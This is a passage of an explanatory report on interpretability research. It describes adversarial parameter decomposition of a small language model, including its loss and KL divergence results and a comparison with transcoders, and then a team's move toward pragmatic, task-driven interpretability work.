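*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the combination of partial removals that damages the output most, because random tests are unlikely to find rare but harmful combinations.

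VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position. Many of the pieces have a role people can describe, and some of these roles are spread across several attention heads. For example, one pair of query and key pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

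The decomposition is only approximately faithful to the model. The loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the pieces in place, 2.84 with random partial removals, and 2.94 with only the pieces whose estimated importance was above zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so this last version keeps much of the model's general behaviour but loses most of what the model gained later in training.

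The search for harmful removals is a harder test. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Removing the wrong amounts of some pieces together can therefore destroy the output, even though VPD labels those pieces unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not desirable, so it is unclear how far the method falls short.

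When all four MLPs were replaced, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD had trained on the model's output, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce each layer. In a fairer comparison, where both methods used the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance depended less on being tested with the objective it was trained on.

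Parameter decomposition comes closest to identifying the directions that a model's own weights read and write, but the importance it assigns to each piece depends on the text used to fit the decomposition. Weights that matter only for other kinds of input may therefore appear unused. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation's value along the direction they read was positive or negative.

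### From complete explanations to practical tools

At the end of 2026, the methods that scaled to large models were mostly SAEs and transcoders, whose features may differ from the model's own. At least one leading team, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had meanwhile become less focused on complete explanations, as he described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by measurable progress on tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

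Such tasks may not require a full explanation. For example, a direction that reliably detects a concept can be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't compute with it.
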